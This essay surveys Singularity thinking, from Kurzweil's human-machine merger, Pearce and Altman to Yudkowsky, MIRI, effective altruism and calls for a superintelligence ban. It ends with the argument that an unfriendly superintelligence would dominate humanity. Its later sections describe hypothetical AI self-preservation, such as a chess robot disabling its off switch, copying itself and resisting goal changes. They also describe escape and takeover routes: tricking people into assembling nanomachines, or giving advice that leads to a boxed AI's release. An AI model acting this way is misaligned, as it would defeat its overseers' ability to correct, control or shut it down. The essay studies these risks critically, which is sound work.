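The merger thesis is a direct answer to the fear of a hostile superintelligence. Kurzweil expects AI to become part of people, so there would be no separate party to take over or replace them. He wrote in 2005 that non-biological intelligence would be embedded in human society and "will reflect our values". The science-fiction writer David Brin has suggested how such a mind might divide its work. In Vinge's paraphrase in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), computers would form a "neo-neocortex" that supplies processing power, while the organic brain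 would keep doing what people have always been good at, wanting things and setting goals.

Kurzweil's own timetable weakens this argument. If AI reaches human level in 2029 and the first links to the neocortex arrive in the 2030s, machines will for a time be as capable as people but separate from them, and the merger will not yet protect anyone. Mediafax notes that the later stages are predictions and that nobody has demonstrated the technology for them.

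The biological brain's shrinking share of the mind is another difficulty. If a person's mental capacity grows a millionfold while the brain stays the same, the brain supplies one millionth of the total. In his 2010 notes, Vinge wrote that biological life has its virtues but "doesn't have legs" in this context, and that the machine side has far more room to grow. Brin's arrangement works only if a very small organic part can keep directing a very large artificial one.

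Kurzweil acknowledges the dangers, including engineered viruses, self-copying nanorobots and AI that escapes control, though critics have often accused him of passing over them. He proposes funding defensive technology, watching for dangerous pathogens and, in a few cases, pausing particular lines of work. He complains that the pessimists leave out the benefits. In *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, he thanked Lanier for acknowledging what technology could do for people. He added that it was not always clear whether Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned that new technologies might make humans extinct, had "another half to his manifesto".

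Kurzweil's answer is more persuasive for viruses than for AI. Doctors can develop a vaccine against a virus, but for an AI that escapes control he mainly recommends strengthening liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, because he expects machines to take their values from the people around them. The unfriendly-AI camp disputes that expectation, so his answer will satisfy only readers who already share it.

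### Small steps and lasting identity

Many people find augmentation attractive because they hope it will come in small steps. People would buy a device because it helped them, and give it up if it didn't. The maker would fix its faults, the price would fall, and more people would try it. Those who had lived with one version could judge whether they wanted the next. Vinge noted in 2010 that many enthusiasts regard intelligence amplification as "a safe and comforting path" for this reason. If people become smarter as the world changes, they may find the Singularity as easy to follow as earlier technological revolutions. Vinge accepted that augmentation could proceed gradually, but did not think it would be especially safe if it came abruptly.

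Kurzweil expects people to gradually replace their brains' functions with implants, so that the non-biological share of their thinking grows. He also has a theory of how they would remain the same people. He begins one of the essays he chose for the *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near* by asking whether he is just the molecules in his body. He thinks he isn't, and suggests that people see themselves as evolving patterns. The body replaces its molecules all the time, and nobody thinks this makes someone a different person. If the pattern is what matters, a slow change from neurons to electronics should be no more of a threat to identity.

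But the pattern theory also implies that identity could survive without gradual replacement. RIA Novosti quotes Kurzweil as saying that a person's identity would survive the destruction of the biological brain, because a digital brain could keep copying itself. If a copy made in an instant is the same person, then preserving identity does not require small steps. If the copy is only an imitation, as many people would say of "You 2", then a matching pattern is not enough, and Kurzweil needs another explanation of why gradual replacement is safe.

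Values raise a similar difficulty, because small changes add up if they tend in the same direction. If each upgrade preserved 99 per cent of what a person cared about, only about 37 per cent would remain after a hundred upgrades, though no single step would have seemed alarming. Vinge argued in 1993 that a mind that hopes to live for ever must keep growing, and he wondered how much sympathy the enlarged mind would have for the person it had once been. It would contain all of that person and much more. He thought the best anyone could hope for was new life growing gradually out of the old.

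### Pearce's biological version

The British philosopher David Pearce wants intelligence to grow mainly in living tissue. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) begins with parents who choose or edit their children's genes. The children grow up more intelligent and design better edits for the next generation. Pearce concedes that this loop is slow, because each cycle takes a human generation, and he expects it to play out over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years.

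Adults who edit their own genes could go much faster. Pearce imagines "biohackers" who edit single genes at first and later groups of hundreds, helped by "narrow" AI, software built for particular tasks. The software would simulate an edit, the user would adjust it, and the software would run the simulation again. A person who became smarter this way would be better at planning the next edit. This is Good's feedback loop, but with people improving themselves. Pearce concludes that humanity will drive the intelligence explosion, in which case its successors would also be its descendants.

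Pearce's own example shows how hard the work would be. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene called NR2B, and the mice learned better but became more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a human who tried the same thing might add a variant of another gene, SCN9A, that reduces pain. That edit could have effects of its own, and the number of interactions to consider grows quickly. Proper trials would take decades because humans live so long, and Pearce doubts that ethics committees would approve most of them. He therefore expects people to experiment on themselves. This fits the gradualist ideal of free choice, but it abandons the idea that each step will be carefully tested before it spreads.

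Pearce also gives his own reason for doubting that faster chips lead to superintelligence. He divides intelligence into six abilities:

- combining sensations into a single picture of the world
- being a unified self
- understanding other minds
- telling what matters from what is trivial
- exploring different states of consciousness
- the rule-following, mathematical reasoning that IQ tests measure

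He argues that only mathematical reasoning has clearly benefited from faster computers, and he doubts that digital computers can be conscious. His explanation is partly that the brain relies on quantum effects, a view he admits is not mainstream. The physicist Max Tegmark has calculated that the brain's warmth would destroy such effects within about a tenth of a trillionth of a second. The argument also matters less for the question of control than for what a mind is, because a machine much better than people at science and strategy could be dangerous even if it felt nothing.

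Language models have made Pearce's position harder to hold. An updated edition of the essay on his website, HedWeb (2026), calls them the biggest philosophical challenge to its thesis since 2012. An AI model appears to have drafted the update.

### The gentle singularity

The best-known recent statement of gradualism is *The Merge* (2017) by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Altman argued that people and machines had already been merging for a few years, since phones directed what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt. He said the merger could take forms such as electrodes in the brain or becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought a merger was probably the best outcome available. He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better for them to form one team.

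By June 2025 Altman's emphasis had changed. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff had started and was much less strange than one might expect. Scientists were telling him that AI had made them two or three times as productive, and AI was helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version" of self-improvement. He wrote that people are astonished by each new ability but soon take it for granted, and that in the 2030s they will still love their families and swim in lakes.

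Altman supports this by noting that exponential curves look vertical to someone facing forward and flat to someone looking back. This is true at every point on the curve, so no single moment stands out as the Singularity. But people may still be unable to keep up, even if the curve is smooth. If some ability doubles every year, each year adds as much as all the previous years together, while people go on learning and passing laws at roughly the speed they always have.

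Altered humans hardly appear in the essay. Altman mentions brain-computer interfaces once, as something that might follow a breakthrough in materials, and supposes that "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'". He says the merger will happen slowly but doesn't explain how. In his account, artificial intelligence grows and people benefit by using it. He has since returned to the older language of augmentation. The Nation (2026) quotes him as wanting to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, and contrasts this with his 2017 warning that humans might be only a "biological bootloader" for digital minds.

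In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people cannot adapt to something that kills them, or compete with something much more capable than they are. He also doubted that a merger would last, citing chess. Teams of humans and computers, which Vinge had wanted to see in tournaments, beat computers for a while, but eventually the humans had nothing to add.

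Altman's kind of gradualism is also difficult to test. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that someone who expects the change to begin while daily life still seems normal can treat each new AI ability as another sign that it has arrived. Kurzweil's dates are easier to test, because readers can check in 2045 whether he was wrong.

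Altman proposes to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so he does not claim that the gentle path is safe by default. Mowshowitz complained that Altman gives no idea in the essay how to solve that problem. Kurzweil had hoped that machines would absorb human values by growing up among people, whereas Altman treats alignment as an unsolved technical problem on which the rest of his plan depends.

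## The communities that came to fear an unfriendly superintelligence

### A plan to outrun nanotechnology

The belief that intelligence alone will not make a machine kind comes largely from people who at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Yudkowsky, the best known of them, was born in 1979 and grew up with great faith in technology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, one of his later essays about his youth on Read the Sequences, he recalls reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at age nine. In it, Pournelle was answering writers who said that the Earth would soon run out of resources.

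By the age of 17, Yudkowsky had joined the Extropians' mailing list. In November 1996 he noticed that members were talking about approaching someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, but nobody had done it, so he wrote a letter himself. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the person that technologies for enhancing intelligence would be far more powerful than the material wealth that nanotechnology promised.

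Three years later, nanotechnology frightened Yudkowsky. In *The Plan to Singularity*, published on 1 January 2000, he expected armies and other powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could, then use them for blackmail or attack. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, although Cold War veterans sometimes said they didn't know how the world had avoided one. He thought nanoweapons would lack those limitations and could kill everyone on Earth.

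His remedy was a seed AI that would become powerful enough to prevent the catastrophe. To see whether it could arrive in time, he estimated when each technology would appear if progress continued at its current rate, nobody intervened, and none of the other technologies arrived first to speed up its development.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
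| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link minds to computers | 2020 |
| People whose brains were altered in childhood start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

These were rough midpoints. He had earlier put a 95 per cent chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the midpoint, and then moved the date forward after several laboratory advances.

On these figures AI would come ten years too late, so somebody had to speed it up. Yudkowsky thought this was possible because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. Uploading would come thirty years after nanotechnology and was much harder to speed up, and altered children would need time to grow up. Some kinds of augmentation could still arrive in time, since he expected the headbands as early as AI and the more rational adults even earlier, but he did not think anyone would pay for it. A reader commenting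 on his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) quoted Yudkowsky as saying in December 2002 that research on human enhancement would need at least a hundred million dollars a year to get started, and a way around the legal problems with the US drug regulator.

Yudkowsky kept augmentation as an emergency measure. If nanotechnology came before AI, researchers might attach tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons, and the volunteer might then become clever enough to write a seed AI or deal with the crisis in some other way. But machines that could work safely inside a body would be harder to make than weapons, so the weapons would probably arrive first.

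Yudkowsky also had an argument for people who trusted uploads more than AI. He wrote that people could not "afford to be picky" about what kind of Singularity they got. He judged every action by how it changed the chances of the possible futures. Suppose one policy has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a Singularity and a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war, while for another the chances are 45 and 20 per cent. If a Singularity counts as +1, a war as −1 and anything else as zero, the policies score 0.20 and 0.25. The second is better, although it makes a Singularity less likely. By the same reasoning, someone who sabotaged AI research in the hope of a kinder, human-born superintelligence would delay both kinds and make war more likely.

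Yudkowsky thought about $100,000 would be enough to start work on the plan, with $300,000 within reach to keep it going for three years. Volunteers would write the core software in the open, and companies would adopt it because it helped programmers find mistakes in their code. The profits would attract more developers, until the project had enough people and computers to build the seed AI. He wanted no attention from politicians or television. If governments tried to regulate AI, he thought Singularitarians should oppose the rules or evade them, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

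He expected nanoweapons by about 2010, but at the end of 2026 nobody has built them, while AI has advanced enormously. His guess that AI would prove its worth by helping programmers was more accurate.

### The Singularity Institute and SL4

Yudkowsky's supporters gathered on a mailing list called SL4, whose first message was sent on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to measure how much future technology a person could contemplate calmly. Someone at level zero is comfortable with the technology of the day. Level three includes nanotechnology and human-level AI, and level four includes the Singularity. In the *Plan* he advised writers not to take readers up more than two levels at once, and thought *Wired* readers could cope with level three.

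The Extropians' list had covered many subjects, from diet to digital money. The SL4 list was for people who already accepted that superhuman minds were coming and wanted to discuss what to do about it, so the danger of AI could become a main subject there.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence followed on 27 July 2000. Its first money came from Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who had made their fortune in the internet business. Yudkowsky soon declared much of the *Plan* obsolete because he had become more hopeful about designing a seed AI with few resources. The Institute would use a small private team instead of the open-source industry.

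In 2001, within a year of the Institute's founding, Yudkowsky gave it a new problem to work on when he asked in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* whether an artificial mind would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Friendly AI", described the design features he thought would make an AI benevolent and the ways its psychology would probably differ from a human's. He still wanted to start programming as soon as funding arrived.

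### How Yudkowsky stopped trusting intelligence

Yudkowsky at first thought no such design was necessary. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, on Read the Sequences, he recalls that in 1997 he believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people could.

Yudkowsky had what he regarded as a proof that people ought to build a superintelligence, and he reconstructs it in Read the Sequences' *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, he argued, every action is worth the same, so that possibility can't affect anybody's choice. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing matters, only the 10 per cent chance that something does is relevant to the decision. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers have failed for thousands of years to find out what it is, so people need a superintelligence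 to tell them. Anyone who objected that the machine would wipe out humanity was claiming either that this was the right thing to do or that there was no right thing to do, and if there was no right thing to do, there was no reason not to build it.

The argument overlooks the possibility of a machine that knows exactly what people mean by "right" but pursues other goals. Yudkowsky had assumed any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. He also thought that the race against nanoweapons excused him from defining "intelligence" or "meaning" precisely.

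Yudkowsky's trust extended even to superintelligences that would break people up for their atoms. In the *Singularitarian Principles*, he wrote that perhaps such machines would be right, and people who became intelligent enough to understand the issues would agree and commit suicide. He refused to hope for a happy future that went against the ultimate good.

He gave up this position gradually. At first he treated Friendly AI as insurance, in case his views about morality were wrong. This fallback let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he was mistaken, and later 20 per cent, without abandoning the project. He came to regard this as a weakness, because small concessions let him repair his old plan when he should have started again.

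The final step came from a science-fiction story that Yudkowsky was trying to write, as he explains in Read the Sequences' *My Naturalistic Awakening*. In the story, a physical effect forced a particular outcome to happen. If C had to happen, then so did B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. The effect had no mind and had not evolved. Yudkowsky compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three made a narrow range of outcomes likely out of a vast number of possible ones. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

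This changed how Yudkowsky saw AI. A powerful AI needs a model that predicts what each action would lead to, and a utility function, which is a rule for scoring the results. The model can be accurate whatever the utility function rewards, so a powerful AI could steer the future toward almost anything. He then reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have exterminated humanity for no purpose. As far as the design made sense at all, the AI would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and energy stores that nobody would use.

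Yudkowsky wrote these accounts in 2008, and they read like a conversion story. He warns that he can hardly bear to reread his old work and isn't sure of the order of events, or even the years. He dates the crucial change to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, while Yudkowsky and Ruby's guide to the essays, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, puts it in 2003. But the doubts he had already expressed in the *Principles* by April 2001 support the general course of events he describes.

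The insight is an argument about what is possible. It is a good reason to reject the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine must be good, but it doesn't show how likely real developers are to build a bad one.

Yudkowsky had believed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, nothing could go wrong with it. He compared himself to a teenager who agrees that car crashes kill people but doesn't wear a seat belt. He now thought that being more careful than rival projects would not save anyone, because nature did not grade "on a curve". He changed his plan and decided that he would have to work out how to make an AI safe before writing any code.

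Shane Legg, an AI researcher from New Zealand, thought this strategy would fail. Commenting on the 2008 essay, he predicted that solving the problem of Friendly AI would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. A small group that insisted on doing both would therefore not be first, and its work would be unlikely to affect the future. Yudkowsky answered that a group that launched an AI without understanding it would gain nothing worth having. Two years later Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. He was right that others would move first, but his prediction did not address Yudkowsky's worry about what they might build.

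### The blogs, Oxford and the effective altruists

Over the next few years, the Institute became better known for its ideas than for its software. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He warned that "artificial intelligence" was now a misleading name for such a system and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

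Yudkowsky found a larger audience on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that opened in November 2006, sponsored by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He and Robin Hanson, who by then taught economics at George Mason University and was affiliated with the Oxford institute, were its main writers. For about two years Yudkowsky wrote almost daily on probability, the psychology of error, evolution and morality, often with AI in the background. For six years he had missed a danger he later considered obvious, and he wanted others to learn to think well enough to see it sooner. One reader guessed that the blog was really his project for human enhancement, though another recalled that Yudkowsky had denied it.

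In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog about whether a single AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky moved his essays to LessWrong, which he founded in February 2009. Its readers called themselves rationalists and began to meet in person, and some moved to Berkeley, California, to live and work near one another. Like the Extropians, they hoped to improve themselves, but mostly by correcting their reasoning. Many of them also learned about the danger of AI on the site.

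The subject gained an academic home in 2005, when Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute to study the largest questions about humanity's future. At a conference in Oxford in 2008, the institute asked participants how likely various disasters were to wipe out humanity before 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent for superintelligent AI and the same for nanotechnological weapons. This was an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, but it suggests that Yudkowsky's earlier fear of nanotechnology still had as much support as his later fear of AI.

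Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than any blog to make concern about the danger of AI respectable. Yudkowsky's work on a runaway intelligence explosion influenced the book, according to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 after years of administrative disputes, but by then its former staff and students were working on AI risk in many other places.

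Effective altruism also grew up partly in Oxford. Its members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. At first they focused mainly on global poverty, but many came to care about human extinction because it would also prevent the lives of all future generations. If the stakes are that high, even a small reduction in the risk may do more good than most charity.

Critics had already compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, Phil Goetz said that fear of an unfriendly AI worked the same way, since a large enough disaster outweighs any doubts about its probability. Carl Shulman, who later worked at the Oxford institute, answered that asteroids can also wipe out humanity, and that their risk is fairly easy to estimate and people know how to spend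 money on reducing it. If the risk from AI were small enough, donors should fund work on asteroids instead. On this view, work on AI risk deserves money only if the danger is reasonably likely, however large the disaster would be.

Donors found the case convincing. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, began making large grants for work on AI risk in the mid-2010s. By then, fifteen years after Yudkowsky had hoped for $100,000, people could make whole careers out of their concern about superintelligence.

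### The Singularity Summits

For several years, the people who expected humans to merge with machines and the people who feared machines shared their biggest conference, the Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute organised the first one at Stanford University in May 2006, with support from Kurzweil's website and the investor Peter Thiel. The speakers included Kurzweil, More, Drexler, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, along with sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted Kurzweil's timetable, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who disliked the goal. Later Summits took place in San Francisco, San Jose and New York, and Kurzweil served as a director of the Institute from 2007 to 2010.

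Both sides had reasons to cooperate. Kurzweil drew audiences that Yudkowsky could not, and the Institute gave Kurzweil's readers a serious discussion of what might go wrong. Both sides also believed that machines might reach human level within a few decades, an idea most scientists of the time dismissed.

The Summits also helped people who wanted to build AI. In 2010 Legg and his colleague Demis Hassabis attended the San Francisco Summit partly to meet Thiel, who became one of the first investors in DeepMind. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anybody else to speed up AGI, because he had interested so many people in it. Altman was teasing an opponent, but his point is hard to dismiss, because the community that warned about the technology had also told ambitious people that it was possible and would matter more than anything else.

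In December 2012 the Institute sold the Summit, along with its own name and web address, to Singularity University. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. People had often confused it with Singularity University, and it now wanted to concentrate on mathematical research into how to make an advanced AI pursue the right goals.

The rest of the unfriendly-AI camp dropped the word "Singularity" at about the same time. Bostrom mostly avoided it in *Superintelligence*, complaining that people had used it in too many senses and that it had become associated with techno-utopianism. Researchers who wanted computer science departments to take them seriously preferred the terms "AI safety" and "alignment". Kurzweil and Singularity University kept using the word, so a newcomer in 2014 could easily have taken the two camps for unrelated movements.

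### From research to a ban

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the unfriendly-AI camp reached a new public audience. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, and said governments should be ready to enforce it by bombing illegal data centres. He had once advised Singularitarians to move abroad to escape regulation, but the halt he now proposed would apply in every country. MIRI had lost confidence that researchers would solve alignment in time, and in 2024 it made persuading the public and governments its first priority.

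*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, appeared on 16 September 2025 and became a bestseller. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods, everyone will die. Yudkowsky now favours a long halt to AI development and hopes people will use the time to make humans more intelligent, so he has moved toward the augmentation camp on that point.

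The following month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

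In 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark (2025) wrote that he had offered the new statement to the heads of all the leading American AI companies and that none had signed. An employee of one company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he had not feared for his career.

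Tegmark concluded that people who worry about AI had split into two groups. Some think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism or competition with China, and want their own company or country to build it first and make it safe. This group tends to prefer voluntary commitments. Others think nobody should race to build it, and want binding safety standards like those for drugs, which companies may not sell until independent experts have approved them.

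The argument for racing to build superintelligence is close to Yudkowsky's in 2000. He wanted it built quickly because he believed that something worse, nanotechnology weapons, would otherwise come first. Supporters of racing now fear that a rival laboratory or a foreign government will build superintelligence first. The comparison doesn't settle who is right, since competition between AI developers is real, while the nanoweapons never came. But it explains how two groups that both fear superintelligence can disagree about whether to race.

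Several people who replied to Tegmark disliked the division. One thought that governments should seek a worldwide agreement and that researchers should prepare in case none came, but that a relatively responsible developer should not stop while others continued. An employee of OpenAI objected that nobody had defined "superintelligence" clearly enough to ban it, and feared that a ban would drive the work into secrecy. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a longer reply, calls Tegmark's framing counterproductive. Others welcomed the division, and one wrote that earlier statements had blurred the difference between people who wanted to prevent superintelligence and people trying to build it.

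In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the demand for a ban to the US Congress with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause the development of advanced AI, outlaw superintelligence and create a federal department for AI. It would also forbid systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, the magazine *Reason* complained that this could make some existing AI illegal. Congress has not passed the bill. Casar has since said that his priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, the kind the Singularity Institute set out to create in 2000.

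In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, reported by Our World in Data, 73 per cent of Americans polled said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a danger without expecting it, and the question did not distinguish between a threat from the machines' own goals and one from the people who use them. Still, most of the public now has an opinion on the central question of SL4, a list for the few people who could contemplate the Singularity calmly.

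## The case that an unfriendly superintelligence would dominate humanity

Yudkowsky's discovery that a clever machine need not be a kind one was only the start of the camp's case. He, Bostrom and others built it into a longer argument, which in its strongest form has six steps:

1. Machine minds can far exceed human minds.
2. Intelligence does not fix a mind's goals.
3. Most goals give a capable machine reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown.
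4. Human values are a small target, so a near miss can be disastrous.
5. The first superintelligence may be able to prevent rivals.
6. People must therefore deal with the danger before the system exists.

Small doubts about the steps add up. Someone who gives each of the first five steps a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 59 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, the figure falls to about 33 per cent.

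Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who has spent his career trying to build AGI, accepts much of this case. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) agreed that machines could become vastly more intelligent than people. He mainly objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky showed that a disaster was possible, then wrote as if they had shown it was likely.

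### Faster minds and better minds

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared the brain's speed and heat output with physical limits. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, gives off about 15,000 attojoules of heat, about five million times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature (0.003 attojoules). Yudkowsky concluded that a brain could in principle run a million times faster without being any smaller or colder. Such a mind would live a subjective year in about 31 seconds, and a thousand years in less than nine hours.

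Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence could be dangerous even if it at first needed human hands to carry out its plans. He compared it to people locked in a box who could affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that moved a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. They would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms. He suggested that a machine might work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and pay or trick somebody into mixing the products, which would assemble themselves into a crude nanomachine. DeepMind's AlphaFold program can now predict the shapes of most natural proteins, but nobody has built the nanomachine, so protein folding was evidently not the only obstacle.

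Vinge used "weakly superhuman" for a mind that thinks like a person, only faster. A strongly superhuman mind would also think better, and he doubted that speed alone could produce one. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever produce a human insight. But he thought even a weakly superhuman mind would be hard to confine, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would have years to devise helpful advice that happened to lead to escape.

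Yudkowsky thought people underestimate strong superintelligence because they picture a human genius. On his scale, the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, and a superintelligence could be as far above both of them as they are above a mouse. Goertzel agrees.

These figures show how far physics would let machines surpass the human brain, but not whether engineers will ever build such machines or how to write the software. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up experiments, so a mind that needs the result of a five-year drug trial may have to wait five years, unless it can find out some other way. But the argument requires far less than a millionfold speedup. A research group that thought a hundred times faster than its rivals could do a century's thinking in a year.

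### Intelligence and goals

A machine that could wipe out humanity might have no reason to do so. Yudkowsky warned against inferring what a superintelligence would do from what it could do. He called this the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after the example of concluding that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build them.

The second step concerns a superintelligence's goals, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave it its standard form. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, a mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and "final goal" to mean something an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on a beach, calculate the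 digits of pi or make paperclips. Bostrom thought it would be easier to give a machine a simple goal like one of these than to give it human values.

He allowed for exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Some philosophers believe that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and want to act on them. Bostrom replied that his thesis concerns intelligence in a narrow sense, which may not amount to full rationality. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. In the same way, a machine might fail to recognise moral truths and still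 be very good at achieving its goals.

Goertzel objected to the words "in principle", arguing that thermodynamics also allows a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, yet nobody worries about that. He argued that the useful question is which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have in practice. In 2012 he had told Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute that a superintelligent mind was very unlikely to organise itself around a goal as stupid as making paperclips.

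David Weinbaum, a researcher in Brussels who goes by the name Weaver, rejects the thesis outright. He and his colleague Viktoras Veitas describe "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind revises its goals and forms new ones as it interacts with the world. Goertzel compares this to a child's development, because children become interested in new things as well as getting better at what they already want to do. On this view, ability and goals shape each other as they develop, and a machine that could never change its first goal would not be very intelligent.

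If Weaver is right, a superintelligence would probably not make paperclips forever, but it might still be unsafe, because a mind that outgrows its first goals may also outgrow its concern for people. Goertzel himself thinks an AGI that freely rewrites itself will probably stop pursuing the goals it started with. His better argument is that developers build and teach minds rather than picking them at random from all the possible ones, and the results will reflect that. Bostrom's thesis gives no probability for a bad goal, and he noted that it does not show how easy a good one would be to install.

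### The chess robot that stays switched on

The third step is that some behaviour is useful for nearly every goal, so a machine's behaviour is partly predictable even if its goal could be almost anything. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro used a chess-playing robot as his example. Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Its designers need not have given it any wish to live. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reasoned that a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this, but that some adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to object.

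Suppose the robot gets a point for each win and expects to win 500 games over the next year. If there is a 50 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off tonight, its expected score is 250. Disabling the switch raises its expected score to 500, and the goal includes no penalty for doing so. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro extended the reasoning to resources. The robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. Spreading copies of itself over many places would make the loss of any one copy matter less.

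Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with something else, and Bostrom argued that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue an instrumental goal without feeling one, as most people do when they fill in tax returns to stay out of trouble.

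Bostrom also argued that an agent has reason to protect its final goals from change. If programmers gave the chess robot the goal of gardening, it would win fewer games, so its present goal gives it a reason to resist the change. For a software agent, preserving its goals may matter more than surviving, since a copy with the same goals can carry on the work. Bostrom listed exceptions, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it.

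The argument depends on the machine's goal. Bostrom applied it to goals that extend into the future. If the robot's only goal is to win one game that ends at noon, its owner can switch it off that evening without interfering with that goal. Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, so designers can try to counteract them.

Goertzel complained that nobody knows whether Bostrom's "wide range" of goals means 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent. He compared people who predict the motives of superintelligences to a dog who assumes that superdogs will care mainly about meat, sex and running around in fields. He also thought that machines determined to preserve themselves might lose to machines that were not, because a system free to create any successor has more options than one limited to successors with the same identity and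 goals. This is a reasonable doubt about self-preservation, but it does little to weaken the claim about resources. The winners would still be the systems that built the most powerful successors, and people might be just as much of an obstacle to them.

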